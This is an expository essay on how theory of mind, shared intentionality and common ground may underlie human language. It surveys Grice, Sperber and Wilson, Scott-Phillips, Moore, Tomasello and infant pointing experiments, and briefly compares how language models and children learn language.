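# Shared intentionality and theory of mind as the hard part behind language

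## What had to evolve before there could be language

Language is a system of words or signs, with rules for combining them, that people use to communicate. Nobody has found another species that has language. The first languages left no fossils, and researchers disagree about which part was so hard to evolve. Many linguists point to grammar. Others, including psychologists who study infants and apes, point to two social capacities, theory of mind and shared intentionality. Theory of mind is the capacity to work out what others believe and want. Shared intentionality is the psychologist Michael Tomasello's name for the skills and motives for sharing goals, attention and knowledge with others. The dispute used to concern only the human past, but now that computer programs write fluent prose, it also bears on what else those programs have acquired.

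### Signs, grammar and use

The word "language" covers at least three things, and an explanation of how one of them arose may be no help with the others.

Language combines conventional signs, grammar and use. An English speaker says "dog", a French speaker "chien" and a Dutch speaker "hond", and nothing about dogs favours any of the three. Each sign works because the people around use it too and expect each other to. Grammar combines signs so that their order affects the meaning. "The dog chased the man" and "the man chased the dog" contain the same words but describe different events. Grammar also lets a speaker build sentences that nobody has heard before. A dictionary and a grammar book contain most of the signs and rules of English, but communication also requires a person to use a sentence to do something, such as tell someone a fact.

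It is easy to underrate how much the use of a sentence contributes to what it communicates. Suppose a guest remarks to her host, "It's cold in here." The words and grammar convey roughly that the temperature is low where the speaker is. They leave open how large "here" is (the room, the house, the whole valley) and what counts as cold, since a temperature that is chilly for a sitting room would be warm for a wine cellar. The host shuts the window, although she had not mentioned it or asked for anything. He worked out what she wanted by supposing that she was uncomfortable and wished not to be, that she had noticed the open window next to him, and that she expected him to put all this together. The same words can communicate different things in other situations. A technician coming out of a server room could use them to report that the cooling is running again. A woman viewing a house could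 mutter them to her husband, while the estate agent is upstairs, as a reason not to buy it, and someone who says them after a quarrel at dinner may not be talking about the temperature at all.

### Theory of mind

The host interpreted his guest's remark using theory of mind, the capacity to attribute beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions to others and to use them to predict behaviour. This capacity is also called mind-reading. The term "theory of mind" goes back to Premack and Woodruff's *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?* (1978). They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because people can use a system of inferences about them to predict what others will do.

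Most inferences about what other people want and believe are made without anybody noticing. The entry on theory of mind in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a woman searching through her purse. An onlooker immediately assumes that she wants something, perhaps her phone, and that she thinks it is in the purse. Explaining the search requires both the desire and the belief, because if she wanted the phone but believed she had left it in the kitchen, she would go there instead.

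Attributions of mental states can also nest, and the order of an attribution is the number of mental states it contains. "She thinks it is raining" is first order, and "He thinks she thinks it is raining" is second order. If a man is planning a surprise party for his wife, "He believes that she does not know about the party" is second order. If she has found out and is playing along, "She knows that he believes that she does not know" is third order. Plays also rely on nested attributions. In the third act of *Hamlet*, Polonius hides behind a wall hanging to listen to Hamlet and Gertrude. To follow the scene, the audience must understand that Gertrude knows that Hamlet does not know Polonius is there.

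### The Sally-Anne task

To tell whether a small child attributes beliefs to people at all, psychologists have most often used the false-belief task. It tests whether the child predicts that someone else will act on a belief the child knows to be false. The best-known version has two characters, usually dolls.

1. Sally puts a marble in a basket, covers it and goes away.
2. While she is gone, Anne takes the marble out of the basket and puts it in a box.
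3. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where she will look for her marble.

The right answer is the basket. As Leslie (2000) explains, the child has to consider both Sally's desire for the marble and her belief about where it is, which is false because Anne moved the marble. Experimenters usually add control questions (where is the marble really, and where did Sally put it?) so that they don't mistake a memory lapse for a failure to understand belief.

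Moving the marble lets the experimenter tell whether a child is thinking about Sally's mind or simply saying where the marble is. If Anne had left it alone, the child could answer "the basket" either way. Once it has moved, a child who goes by the marble's actual location says "the box", while one who goes by Sally's belief still says "the basket".

Three-year-olds very often give the wrong answer in false-belief tasks. *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) pooled the results of 178 studies and found the same pattern of development across countries and versions of the task. At 30 months, children were wrong more than 80% of the time. Guessing between two hiding places would be right half the time, so the youngest children were following a wrong rule. At 44 months they were right about half the time, and from about 48 months they did reliably better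 than chance. Each additional year multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 2.94, which takes a child from even odds at 44 months to about 75% correct at 56 months.

Bloom and German (2000) stress that the false-belief task is difficult even for a child who understands that beliefs can be false, because the child has to follow two characters' actions. Wellman and colleagues answered part of this objection by looking at easier versions, such as ones in which the child helps to move the object or hears that the move is a trick. These versions raised scores by about the same proportion at every age, and the same shift from wrong to right answers remained as children got older. Some researchers claim that infants in their second year already understand false beliefs when the test does not require them to answer a question. The findings conflict, and according to the encyclopedia entry, most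 researchers still think children develop this understanding in the preschool years.

Understanding false belief is also only one step in a sequence. Preschoolers in North America and Europe tend to grasp first that two people can want different things, then that they can believe different things, then that a person can be ignorant of something, and then that a person can believe something false. Later still, they grasp that a person can feel one thing and show another. Children in China grasp ignorance before differing beliefs. So a child who fails the Sally-Anne task may know a good deal about minds, and she can already talk, which is a problem for the view that language had to wait for a full theory of mind.

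One change turns this into a second-order task. Sally watches through the keyhole as Anne moves the marble, but Anne doesn't notice her, and the question becomes where Anne thinks Sally will look. The answer is still the basket, even though Sally will actually look in the box.

### Attending together and knowing together

A person can use theory of mind on someone who is unaware of them, as a pickpocket does. Conversation requires shared intentionality, which the participants have together.

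Two strangers at a bus stop are watching a cyclist wobble through traffic. At first they just happen to be looking at the same thing. Then one glances at the other, who glances back with raised eyebrows, and both turn to the cyclist again. They are now in joint attention, which means they attend to the same thing and are both aware that they do so together. In *Shared intentionality*, Tomasello and Carpenter (2007) attribute the difference to the two people "knowing together that they are doing this". If one stranger now says "He'll never make it", the other will know who "he" is.

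She knows because the cyclist has become part of their common ground, which is what people in an exchange know and take each other to know, and so can leave unsaid. Speech relies on it all the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* gives the example "She did it", which is of little use to a hearer who doesn't know who she is or what she did. Gestures rely on common ground even more. Tomasello and Carpenter describe an adult who points at an opaque bucket. If he does this out of the blue, an infant cannot tell whether he means its colour, its material or what is inside. If he makes the same gesture during a game of hiding and finding, the infant will very likely take him to mean that the toy is in the bucket, because both know they are playing the game. Fourteen-month-olds do draw that inference.

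It is hard to spell out what it means to "know together". In the encyclopedia entry *Common Ground*, Clark (2025), a psychologist who has worked on the notion for decades, describes two people, Ken and Maggy, who agree to meet at the British Museum at noon. If they had instead never spoken, and each had heard from a friend that the other would be there at noon, each would still expect to see the other. But Ken would have no idea that Maggy expected him, and if he came late he would not think to apologise. So to know together that they will meet, each must also know that both expect it. By the same reasoning, each must know that both know that, and so on without end.

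Taken literally, this would be a theory of mind of infinite order, and stopping early does not help much. With *n* people, the *k*-th level contains *n*<sup>*k*</sup> separate statements about who knows what, so the first four levels come to

*n* + *n*² + *n*³ + *n*⁴.

That makes 30 statements for Ken and Maggy, 340 for a party of four, and more than 11,000 for a guide with nine tourists. Clark calls such totals clearly implausible for actual mental processes, which seems right.

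The solution he finds plausible comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who in 1969 replaced the endless list with a shared basis. Ken and Maggy agreed out loud to meet at noon. Each knows that they made the agreement, and the agreement indicates to each of them that both know of it and that they will meet at noon. These three conditions are enough for either person to work out as many levels of "she knows that I know" as they need, which is usually none. Joint attention provides the same kind of basis without words. After the two strangers at the bus stop exchange glances, neither has to calculate what the other knows about the cyclist.

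Clark distinguishes personal common ground, which two people build from experiences they have had together, from communal common ground, which they have because they belong to the same community and can assume they both do. Doctors share "infarction" in this way, and English speakers share "dog". On this view, conventional signs are themselves part of common ground, which blurs the division between signs and their use. However, Clark is describing adults who already talk, so his analysis does not settle whether the social capacities had to come first, or how much of them our ancestors needed before the first conventional sign.

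### What was rare

Language needs some ingredient that evolution seldom produces, and most proposals place it in either grammar or social cognition. The linguist Noam Chomsky, the best-known proponent of the grammar view, proposes an operation called Merge, which joins two linguistic units into a new unit that can itself be joined with others, without limit. On the social cognition side, *Understanding and sharing intentions* (2005), by Tomasello and colleagues, argues that what chiefly sets human thinking apart from that of other animals is that people can do things together with goals and intentions they share, and that this ability made it possible, among other things, to create linguistic symbols.

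*What enables human language?* (Arnon, Carmel and colleagues, 2025), a review in *Science* by researchers from fields as far apart as genetics and the study of sign languages, argues that any account resting on a single decisive factor is untenable. It describes language as a combination of several capacities, each with its own history and many of them present in other animals. One is the ability to learn new sounds by ear, which apes and monkeys are poor at but some birds, bats, whales, seals and elephants have. Because this ability appears on so many branches of the tree of life, it is a weak candidate for the rare capacity that made language possible. The combination may have been the rare part. Even so, the review singles out one social trait that researchers rarely observe in nonhuman animals, a strong inner drive to share information.

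Rarity matters to people who forecast AI because of the idea of a hard step, a necessary evolutionary step that is expected to take longer than a planet stays habitable. If language depended on a hard step, a natural question is whether engineers have got past it. Fluent output does not answer this question, because a system that produces it may or may not have what made language possible.

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers arranged in layers, trained to predict the next piece of text. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes how it works. Software cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments ("unhappiness" might become "un", "h" and "appiness"), and the network gives a probability to every token that could come next. After "It's cold in", the word "here" should get a high probability. In pretraining,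 developers run the network over enormous quantities of text, largely from the internet, and a procedure adjusts the numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable, so nobody has to label the text. In post-training, developers shape the model's responses by training it on examples of instructions properly followed, on people's ratings of its answers, and on problems where it is rewarded for reaching a correct solution, often after writing out intermediate steps.

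Given the line "It's cold in here", a model fresh from pretraining might well continue with the next line of a novel, since such lines appear in novels. After post-training, it is more likely to ask whether the heating is on. Children learn language differently from how a model learns in either phase. By their first birthday, infants point at things just to share their interest with someone, months before they can put two words together. Pretraining starts from finished sentences that people wrote for other people, and any theory of mind or common ground a model has must come from those sentences or from later training.

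## Communication as showing and inferring intentions

Theorists have two main accounts of how individuals communicate. In the code model, a sender encodes a message as a signal and a receiver decodes it. In the inferential model, the sender gives evidence of what she intends, and the receiver infers her meaning from it. If ordinary talk depends on such inference, people may have needed some theory of mind before they could have a language. Estimates of how much they needed range from four nested mental states down to one or none.

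### The code model

*Nonhuman Primate Communication, Pragmatics, and the Origins of Language* (Scott-Phillips, 2015) describes quorum sensing, in which bacteria communicate by code. Each cell releases a small molecule and monitors its concentration. One rule makes a cell produce the molecule in certain surroundings, and another makes it change its behaviour once the concentration passes a threshold. The system works because the two rules match, and no bacterium has to know anything about any other. People often picture speech in the same way, with speakers encoding thoughts in words and listeners decoding them.

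English does contain a code, since "dog" reliably stands for dogs. But a hearer who has decoded a sentence may still not know what the speaker meant, as with "It's cold in here". *Expression unleashed* (Heintz and Scott-Phillips, 2022) gives the example of "It's raining", which can be advice to take an umbrella or news that someone's parents won't be visiting after all.

The code model explains little about the example of the parents, even if the situation is added to the code so that a sentence plus a situation yields a message. The hearer has to know that the parents were coming only if it stayed dry, and that the speaker knows this and expects him to think of it. The relevant parts of the situation are largely in people's heads. Scott-Phillips, in *Pragmatics and the aims of language evolution*, calls the sort of dependence on context that can be added to a code "weak" pragmatics (pragmatics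 is the study of meaning in context) and points out that it is widespread in nature. He uses "strong" pragmatics to mean the capacity to communicate by expressing and recognising intentions, which he thinks only humans are likely to have.

### Grice and the empty cup

The inferential model goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice, whose article "Meaning" (1957) separated two senses of the word. Dark clouds mean rain because rain can ordinarily be expected to follow them. A person who says "It's going to rain" also means rain, but she may be wrong, and what makes her remark meaningful is the intention behind it. The philosopher Richard Moore, in *Gricean Communication and Cognitive Development*, sets out a revised version of Grice's analysis that many theorists accept. A speaker means something by an utterance, which may be a gesture, if she produces it intending

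1. that her hearer respond in a particular way, and
2. that he recognise that she intends this,

and if she does not also intend to deceive him about either. In place of the ban on deception, Grice himself had required that the hearer respond because he recognises the intention.

Suppose a woman in a café wants another coffee. She could slide her empty cup to the edge of the table while the waiter's back is turned, and hope he notices it. If he refills it, she gets what she wanted, but she hasn't told him anything. Or she could catch his eye and tilt the cup towards him. In that case she wants him to recognise her intention, and he learns that she wants more coffee by recognising it.

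Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson, who developed Grice's ideas into relevance theory, call the intention to change what an audience believes or has in mind an informative intention. A communicative intention is the intention that the audience recognise the informative one. The woman who secretly moves her cup has only an informative intention, while the woman who tilts it has both. The second woman is communicating ostensively, which means that she makes it plain that she intends to inform the waiter and leaves the waiter to infer what she means.

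Sperber counted the orders of attribution that this requires. Applied to the cup, his count (which Moore reports for a pointing gesture) has the waiter grasp that

1. she intends
2. that he believe
3. that she intends
4. that he believe

that her cup is empty. That is a fourth-order attribution. The total depends on how one describes the message. If she wants him to believe that she would like more coffee, her wish adds a fifth mental state. If the tilt is simply a request, he need only grasp that she intends that he believe that she intends that he bring coffee, which is third order. Her own side of the exchange takes one order fewer, because she can have the outermost intention without thinking about it.

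The waiter still has to work out what the tilt means. It could be a complaint about the coffee or about a chip in the rim. According to relevance theory, anyone who recognises that he is being addressed presumes that the act is optimally relevant, meaning that it gives him as much for his effort as the communicator's aims and abilities allow. In a café, a request for a refill easily meets that standard. Heintz and Scott-Phillips note that between two friends in a bar, waving an empty glass suggests staying for another drink. They add that the process is involuntary, so someone who hears a film spoiler can't help understanding it, even if he tries not to.

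They also use this presumption to explain overimitation, the human habit of copying even the useless parts of a demonstration, such as tapping a box before opening it. People reliably do this only when the demonstrator performs the action overtly, as if for their benefit. Other researchers think overimitation evolved for learning a group's culture, so it is suggestive evidence at best.

### Scott-Phillips's case for putting ostension first

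Scott-Phillips argues that ostensive communication makes language possible and that codes make it more powerful, a view he also defends in the book *Speaking Our Minds* (2014). He thinks most researchers have the relation between codes and inference "upside down", because they assume that a shared code makes linguistic communication possible and that inference then makes it more powerful.

1. Communication can work through associations between signals and responses, or through the ability to express and recognise intentions. Nobody has described a third way.
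2. Associations cannot account for everyday talk, because the same words can convey so many different things. Everyday talk is therefore ostensive.
3. Ostensive communication does not need conventions. People can wave an arm or lift a little finger in a way that makes it plain they are trying to communicate.
4. It does need theory of mind. Someone who cannot entertain other people's mental states can neither recognise their intentions nor give them suitable evidence of her own.
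5. Conventions greatly extend what ostensive communicators can express. A cook can ask for help by pushing unchopped vegetables towards a guest, but to ask about things distant in time or space he needs conventional signs.

Scott-Phillips concludes that theory of mind came first, ostensive communication grew out of it, and languages developed later as sets of conventions for people who could already communicate.

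The argument is more convincing about how people communicate now than about how they began to. Ostension can exist without conventions, but it doesn't follow that it once did. Our ancestors may have started with a modest code of calls and gestures and gradually come to use it with more insight into one another. The argument also depends heavily on the claim that there are only two kinds of communication, even though that claim rests on the lack of a rival proposal. *Why language really is not a communication system* also objects that Scott-Phillips gives no reason why mind-reading should have advanced so sharply in humans when other primates seem so limited in it.

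His later work with Christophe Heintz offers a partial answer that starts from the problem of lying. Receivers who lose out by heeding a signal will evolve to ignore it, so animal signals stay confined to narrow topics on which both sides usually gain, such as where the flowers are. People, however, talk about anything, including past and future events that a hearer cannot check. Heintz and Scott-Phillips imagine Mary, who wants Peter to know that some berries are edible. She can give him direct evidence by eating some in front of him. If she instead mimes eating them and pats her stomach, Peter has evidence only of what she wants him to believe, so he can understand her without believing her.

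So Peter must trust Mary to some extent to gain from the mime, while staying alert to being misled. Heintz and Scott-Phillips think this mix of trust and vigilance could evolve gradually where people choose whom to cooperate with and reputations matter. On their account, people at first inform each other without openly showing that they intend to, and those who waste others' attention lose influence. People then benefit from being open about their intention to inform, because this ties their reputation to the message. Audiences in turn benefit from presuming that such messages are worth having. This account makes the rare ingredient partly a matter of trust. It also does without "we-intentionality", a notion close to Tomasello's shared intentionality, because Heintz and Scott-Phillips think that acting as a "we" itself needs explaining.

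### A calculation with two faces

The Rational Speech Act model, which Frank and Goodman introduced in 2012, represents inferences about a speaker's meaning as probabilities. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) works through their example with coloured shapes. The same method applies to a shorter example with two faces, one with glasses and the other with glasses and a hat. The speaker has one face in mind and may say only "glasses" or "hat", and the listener has to guess which face she means.

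The calculation begins with a literal listener, who knows only what the words mean. If he hears "hat", he picks the face with the hat. If he hears "glasses", he gives each face a probability of 1/2, because both have glasses.

A speaker who favours informative words chooses each word in proportion to the chance that it would lead the literal listener to the right face. For the face with the hat, "glasses" would succeed half the time and "hat" every time. Dividing each chance by their total, 3/2, gives a probability of 1/3 for "glasses" and 2/3 for "hat".

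| | says "glasses" | says "hat" |
|---|---|---|
| Face with glasses only | 1 | 0 |
| Face with glasses and hat | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The pragmatic listener reasons backwards from this table. If both faces were equally likely to begin with, then once he hears "glasses" the probability that she means the face without a hat is

1 / (1 + 1/3) = 3/4.

In words, if she had meant the other one, she would probably have said "hat".

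He infers this by modelling the speaker, but the model is shallow. In *Colors in Context* (2017), which applies the method to descriptions of colours, the pragmatic listener reasons about a speaker who reasons about a listener who knows only what words mean. Adding more levels gains little. A speaker who anticipates the pragmatic listener, and a further listener who anticipates her, raise the figure from 3/4 to 5/6, and one more round raises it to 7/8. *Colors in Context* also describes a variant that starts from a literal speaker, who chooses among true words without considering the listener. She would say "glasses" for the face with the hat half the time, and a listener who modelled her that way would reach 2/3.

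According to *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (2024), research on people has mostly studied these low levels, namely the literal and the pragmatic listener, each paired with a speaker one level above, and there is evidence that people interpret messages much as the pragmatic listener does.

The calculation is limited as evidence about minds in two ways. A listener who had only kept count of how this speaker uses "glasses" would also arrive at 3/4, so the model of the speaker need not contain any beliefs or intentions. The game also takes for granted that the speaker is trying to tell the listener something, which the waiter in the café has to notice first.

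### Whether it takes four orders

Children communicate long before they can reliably make fourth-order attributions, which suggests that understanding a tilted cup doesn't require one. Infants point things out to people by about their first birthday, and two-year-olds hold conversations, years before most of them pass a false-belief task. Moore cites experiments in which six-year-olds, but not five-year-olds, could reason about second-order beliefs, and another study in which ten- and eleven-year-olds tracked third-order attributions slightly better than chance and fourth-order ones no better than chance.

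One response is that these tests underestimate children. Sperber holds that humans have an innate capacity for nested attributions, which lets them easily make attributions that look laborious when written out. That would fit with how effortless conversation feels. The tests also require children to follow a long story and answer questions about it, which taxes their memory in a way that understanding a tilted cup doesn't. Moore replies that positing such a capacity amounts to saying that evolution solved the problem, without explaining how. He adds that there is currently no evidence that children who cannot yet talk can make fourth-order attributions.

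His own solution is to split the task in two. Imagine a forager, before there was any language, who finds a promising patch of ground while her companion, some way off, is carrying the digging stick. If she just points at the ground, he may not be looking. If she jumps up and down, he will look, but he won't know what she wants. So she gets his attention and then points. Moore calls the two parts an act of address and a sign. To understand her, the companion needs two thoughts, one after the other:

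- she intends that I attend to her gesture;
- she intends that I look at the ground by her feet.

Both are first order. In the café, the woman addresses the waiter by catching his eye, and the tilted cup is the sign. Everything is out in the open between them, so, as in Lewis's account of common ground, neither has to work out further levels of who knows what. They also don't need to understand that beliefs can be false, as long as they can tell what others want and what they have seen.

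*Meaning as mentalization* mentions a proposal that people may recognise communicative intentions from ostensive signals without necessarily attributing mental content to the sender.

Moore leaves open that adults sometimes have the intentions Sperber described. He accepts that deceiving someone may require a concept of belief, and that the simplest communicators might manage little beyond "Groom me!" His argument is about what a creature needs to start communicating. If it needs as little as he proposes, more elaborate kinds of mind-reading could have developed after language and with its help, and great apes may already communicate in this minimal way. Scott-Phillips acknowledges that researchers disagree about how much theory of mind ostensive communication requires, but insists that it requires some. Moore's pair of first-order attributions is consistent with that.

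It is less clear whether Moore's forager and her companion meet all of Grice's conditions. The companion might bring the stick whether he recognises that she is trying to tell him something or has only looked where she got him to look. Heintz and Scott-Phillips propose testing such cases by having the communicator do exactly the same thing in two settings that differ only in common ground. The fourteen-month-olds who understood a point at a bucket during a hiding game did half of what this test requires. To pass, they would also have to interpret the same gesture differently in another setting, and even that would not show that they nest one intention inside another.

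Dorit Bar-On questions whether an account of language evolution has to begin with intentions to communicate. She argues in *Origins of Meaning* (2013) that animals express their states of mind in complex behaviour. They show these states without intentionally telling anyone, and their audiences recognise them without reasoning it out. Arnold and Bar-On (2020) sketch an approach to language evolution based on signals that openly reveal a psychological state, as a middle way between accounts based on context and accounts based on Grice. Such signalling looks like a candidate for the third kind of communication that Scott-Phillips says nobody has proposed, though he could reply that a signal reliably associated with a state is just a code.

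Bar-On's critics include Włodarczyk, in *Limitations of Non-Gricean Approaches to the Evolution of Human Communicative Abilities*. The obvious difficulty is explaining how communication got from showing to telling. A frightened monkey shows that it is afraid now, but it cannot use the same cry to report that there was a leopard here yesterday.

In *From Signal to Symbol* (2021), Planer and Sterelny propose a long series of increasingly rich protolanguages over the last two million years, with language and cognition evolving together from rudiments found in great apes. If that is right, mind-reading need not have been complete before language began.

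Heintz and Scott-Phillips cite this book among accounts that treat languages as enriched versions of other animals' communication, and they raise two problems for such accounts. First, a growing stock of signs and combinations does little to explain winks, shrugs and improvised mimes. Second, it doesn't explain why deception did not make the system collapse. But they too say that openness about one's intentions comes in degrees and developed gradually. The remaining disagreement is about how far this openness had developed by the time people began to share conventional signs.

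## Shared goals, shared attention and the wish to inform

In 1999 Tomasello thought that only humans have language and culture because only humans understand others as beings with intentions. Then, as he recalls in *Precís of A Natural History of Human Thinking*, experiments began to suggest that great apes also understand that others have goals and see things. Apes still had no language, so he needed something more to explain the difference. In *Understanding and sharing intentions*, he and his colleagues proposed that it was shared intentionality.

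### Skills and motives

An animal could in principle have the skills of shared intentionality without the motives. It might work out what its neighbour is looking for and know where to find it, yet have no wish to help.

The skills build on ordinary individual action. Someone who wants a box open has a goal. Once she chooses a way to open it, she has an intention, which Tomasello and his co-authors define as a goal plus a chosen plan. When two people open the box jointly, each has the goal that they open it together, and the plan contains a part for each of them, such as one holding the box steady while the other cuts. Each has to understand both parts to be able to swap roles or help the other. As they work, they attend jointly to whatever matters for the goal, and what they do and notice together becomes common ground.

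Common ground helps people communicate. In *A New Look at Infant Pointing*, Tomasello, Carpenter and Liszkowski imagine two people walking down a street and talking about the weather. One stops and points at a bicycle leaning against a tree. His companion will be as puzzled as an infant who sees an adult suddenly point at a bucket. But if they both know that she has lost her bicycle, she will understand at once. The relevant knowledge must be shared. Suppose the bicycle has the tyres she has been thinking of buying, but she has never told anyone. She will notice them and conclude that he must mean something else, because he can't know about her plan.

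She also has to work out his motive. The three most basic ones are:

- requesting, if he wants her to do something for him, such as fetch the bicycle;
- informing, if he wants her to know something that she will find useful or interesting, such as where her lost bicycle is;
- sharing an attitude, if he thinks it is a splendid bicycle and wants her to feel the same.

The informative motive is a wish to help, so it is narrower than the informative intention in Sperber and Wilson's theory. A swindler who wants his victim to believe something has an informative intention but lacks the informative motive.

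Requests can also be more or less cooperative. A person can try to make someone act, or he can let her know what he wants and leave the decision to her. Children seem to understand the cooperative kind by 30 months, since they correct an adult who misunderstands their request even when the adult happens to hand over the right thing.

Tomasello and Carpenter argue that shared intentionality did not create totally new abilities in human evolution. It transformed existing ones.

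| Individual ability | Joint counterpart |
|---|---|
| Following someone's gaze to see what she sees | Joint attention |
| Taking part in a group activity while pursuing one's own goal | Collaboration, with a shared goal and shared plans |
| Gesturing to get others to do things | Cooperative communication |
| Learning by watching someone | Learning from someone who demonstrates for the learner's benefit |

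A person who follows a stranger's gaze and spots a snake has learned something useful, but the two are not in joint attention until they exchange glances. Tomasello makes a similar distinction about group activity. Hunters can surround a monkey even if each is only trying to catch it himself and runs to whatever gap the others have left. He tends to interpret group hunting by chimpanzees this way. In his sense, hunters collaborate only if they have the goal of catching the monkey together, have committed themselves to that goal, and know together that they have.

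### From partners to groups

In *A Natural History of Human Thinking* (2014), Tomasello divided the evolution of shared intentionality into two stages. Satne's *A Two-Step Theory of the Evolution of Human Thinking* describes the first stage, joint intentionality, as arising between particular individuals who are doing something together here and now. Each partner can grasp that the other has a different perspective on the same thing, but neither has a notion of how things are regardless of anyone's perspective.

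Collective intentionality came later and involves whole groups, whose conventions and institutions outlast any one encounter. Members learn how "we" do things, where "we" includes ancestors and descendants they will never meet. The pressure to behave well also changes, from concern about what a partner thinks to norms that people enforce on behalf of the whole group.

Children take on this role early. Tomasello and Carpenter describe an experiment in which an adult showed two- and three-year-olds a new activity with a made-up name, such as "daxing". A puppet then did it wrong. Almost all the children protested to some degree, and many told the puppet what it should be doing.

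Conventional signs belong to the collective stage because whole communities share them, whereas pointing needs only two partners with some common ground. Tomasello therefore thinks language could develop only once people had ways of cooperating and attending to things together.

### Two people on the same pavement

The theory depends on what it means to do something jointly. Suppose Ruth and Daniel, who are strangers, get off the same train and walk to the same hospital. They happen to keep the same pace, so they go side by side the whole way. Each can tell where the other is going and knows that the other can tell, and each moves over when the pavement narrows. Now suppose they are friends who agreed at the station to walk there together. Someone watching from across the road might see no difference between the two walks.

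Philosophers disagree about what the friends have and the strangers lack. For Michael Bratman, it is a set of interlocking individual intentions. Satne and Salice (2020), in *Shared intentionality and the cooperative evolutionary hypothesis*, list six conditions from his 1992 account. Applied to the friends, they are:

1. Each intends that the two of them walk to the hospital together.
2. Each intends this to happen partly because the other intends it too, and without coercion.
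3. Each intends that their plans fit together, so that they take one route at one pace.
4. All of this is common knowledge between them.
5. Each responds to what the other does in ways that keep them on course.
6. Each is committed to helping the other, for instance by waiting while the other ties a shoelace.

The strangers do not meet the first condition. Daniel intends to reach the hospital, and it would make no difference to him if Ruth hailed a taxi. Bratman can explain this contrast using only the intentions of individual people, as long as those intentions are about each other.

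Margaret Gilbert, who made walking together her standard example, thinks this leaves something out. Suppose that halfway there, Daniel gets on a bus without a word. Ruth has reason to complain if he is her friend, but not if he is a stranger. On Bratman's account, the shared activity and Daniel's commitment to help both ended when he stopped intending to walk with her. Gilbert argues that the friends made a joint commitment when each openly showed that they were ready to walk together. Neither can cancel it alone, so Daniel should at least have asked whether Ruth minded. Tomasello (2019) takes up this idea in *The moral psychology of obligation*, noting that the sense of obligation has a demanding force and is often tied to promises and similar interactions, in which a breach leads to protest.

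A defender of Bratman could reply that the friends' agreement was a promise, and that promises create obligations whether or not people do anything together. Two people could also set off on the understanding that either may leave at any time, and they would still seem to be walking together until one of them left.

John Searle, among others, treats the "we" attitude as primitive. The friends each think "we are walking to the hospital", and no set of "I intend" thoughts adds up to that, even combined with beliefs about the other person. The strangers have only "I" thoughts. This account fits both cases, and it is attractive for small children because it doesn't require anyone to think about nested intentions. However, it explains little about where the attitude comes from. The attitude can also be mistaken. If Ruth thinks she and Daniel are walking together while he thinks a stranger is following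 him, she has a "we" attitude but they are not walking together. Michael Schmitz's *A History of Emerging Modes?* describes the attitude more richly, as one in which people experience each other as fellow subjects facing the same situation rather than as objects in it.

Tomasello borrows from all three approaches. He calls shared intentionality "we" intentionality and uses Gilbert's idea of a shared commitment, but his definition is a shortened version of Bratman's. Two people act jointly if each has the goal of doing the thing together with the other, and if they have mutual knowledge, or common ground, about both goals. This definition distinguishes the friends from the strangers, but it doesn't explain Ruth's complaint about the bus. According to Schmitz, Tomasello thinks that whether jointness can be reduced to anything simpler is one of the big open questions in this field.

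### Why one-year-olds point

Three-month-olds already extend their index fingers, but infants don't point things out to people until they are about a year old. Tomasello and colleagues argue that infants must first understand other people's goals and attention. From the first months, infants share emotions with adults face to face, taking turns to smile and coo. By about nine months they also understand something about goals. In one experiment, an adult either teased infants with a toy or accidentally dropped it while handing it over. Nine-month-olds were more impatient when teased, but six-month-olds were not. Once infants also understand what others see and attend to, they can point to share what interests them.

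The developmental psychologist Chris Moore and his colleagues doubted this. They thought that 12-month-olds who seem to be sharing their interest in something are really trying to get attention for themselves. Liszkowski, Carpenter and colleagues (2004), in *Twelve-month-olds point to share attention and interest*, tested the idea on 75 German infants. Each infant faced a screen with curtained windows, where puppets, flapping wooden birds or coloured lights appeared. An adult ignored each display until the infant pointed, then reacted for ten seconds in one of four ways:

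- she looked back and forth between the display and the infant and talked excitedly about what they were both seeing;
- she talked excitedly to the infant, about the infant, and never looked at the display;
- she looked at the display in silence;
- she looked at her own hands.

Each infant saw up to ten displays and got the same reaction from the adult each time. Infants whose adult shared their interest pointed at more displays than any other group, but fewer times at each one. The other infants tended to repeat the gesture, as though the adult had missed the message. An infant who only wanted attention should have been content with an adult who talked excitedly to her, so the result counts against Chris Moore's explanation. The result applies to infants who point readily, since the researchers left out 26 who never pointed.

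In *Infant Pointing*, Southgate, van Maanen and Csibra agree that pointing is communicative but think that infants point to learn, which makes the gesture closer to asking "What's that?" The experiment can't rule this out, because the adult who shared the infant's interest was also the only one who said anything about the display ("Yes, he is blue"). In a later experiment described by Tomasello and colleagues, the adult always identified the right object but responded either with "Cool!" or with a bored "Uh". Infants pointed less and less for the bored adult. A wish to share an attitude explains this well, but infants who point to learn may also give up on a bored adult because they expect to learn little from one.

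The informative motive is harder to establish, because it requires showing that the infant points for the adult's benefit. In *12- and 18-Month-Olds Point to Provide Information for Others*, Liszkowski, Carpenter and colleagues (2006) had an adult use or play with six objects in turn, including a pen, a hairclip and a doll. She dropped each one, apparently without noticing, and then looked around for it. If the infant had not pointed after about five seconds, she asked where it was. Of the 25 younger infants, 88% pointed to the missing object at least once, as did 93% of the 28 older ones. Infants pointed on 58% of trials. A coder who did not know the hypotheses classified 95% of these points as informing rather than requesting, because the infants didn't whine, reach or lean towards the object as if they wanted it.

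These results have other possible explanations. A falling object attracts attention, and "Where is the pen?" resembles a naming game that parents play. Liszkowski and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 32 infants, in which the adult was busy with a task such as punching holes in paper. The object she needed for the task and one she didn't need both ended up somewhere else. Infants pointed more often to the one she needed. In a follow-up, the adult had put one object aside herself, while another had fallen without her noticing. Infants pointed more often to the one whose new location she hadn't seen.

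These gestures are hard to interpret as questions, because the infant knows where the object is and the adult does not. The infant needs to know what the adult wants and what she has seen, but doesn't need to understand false belief. This is about as much as Richard Moore's forager needed to know about her companion.

### What they have shared, and with whom

One-year-olds also understand pointing that is meant to help them. Behne, Liszkowski and colleagues (2012) found in *Twelve-month-olds' comprehension and production of pointing* that most infants could use an adult's pointing to find a hidden toy, and that many also reversed roles and pointed for the adult.

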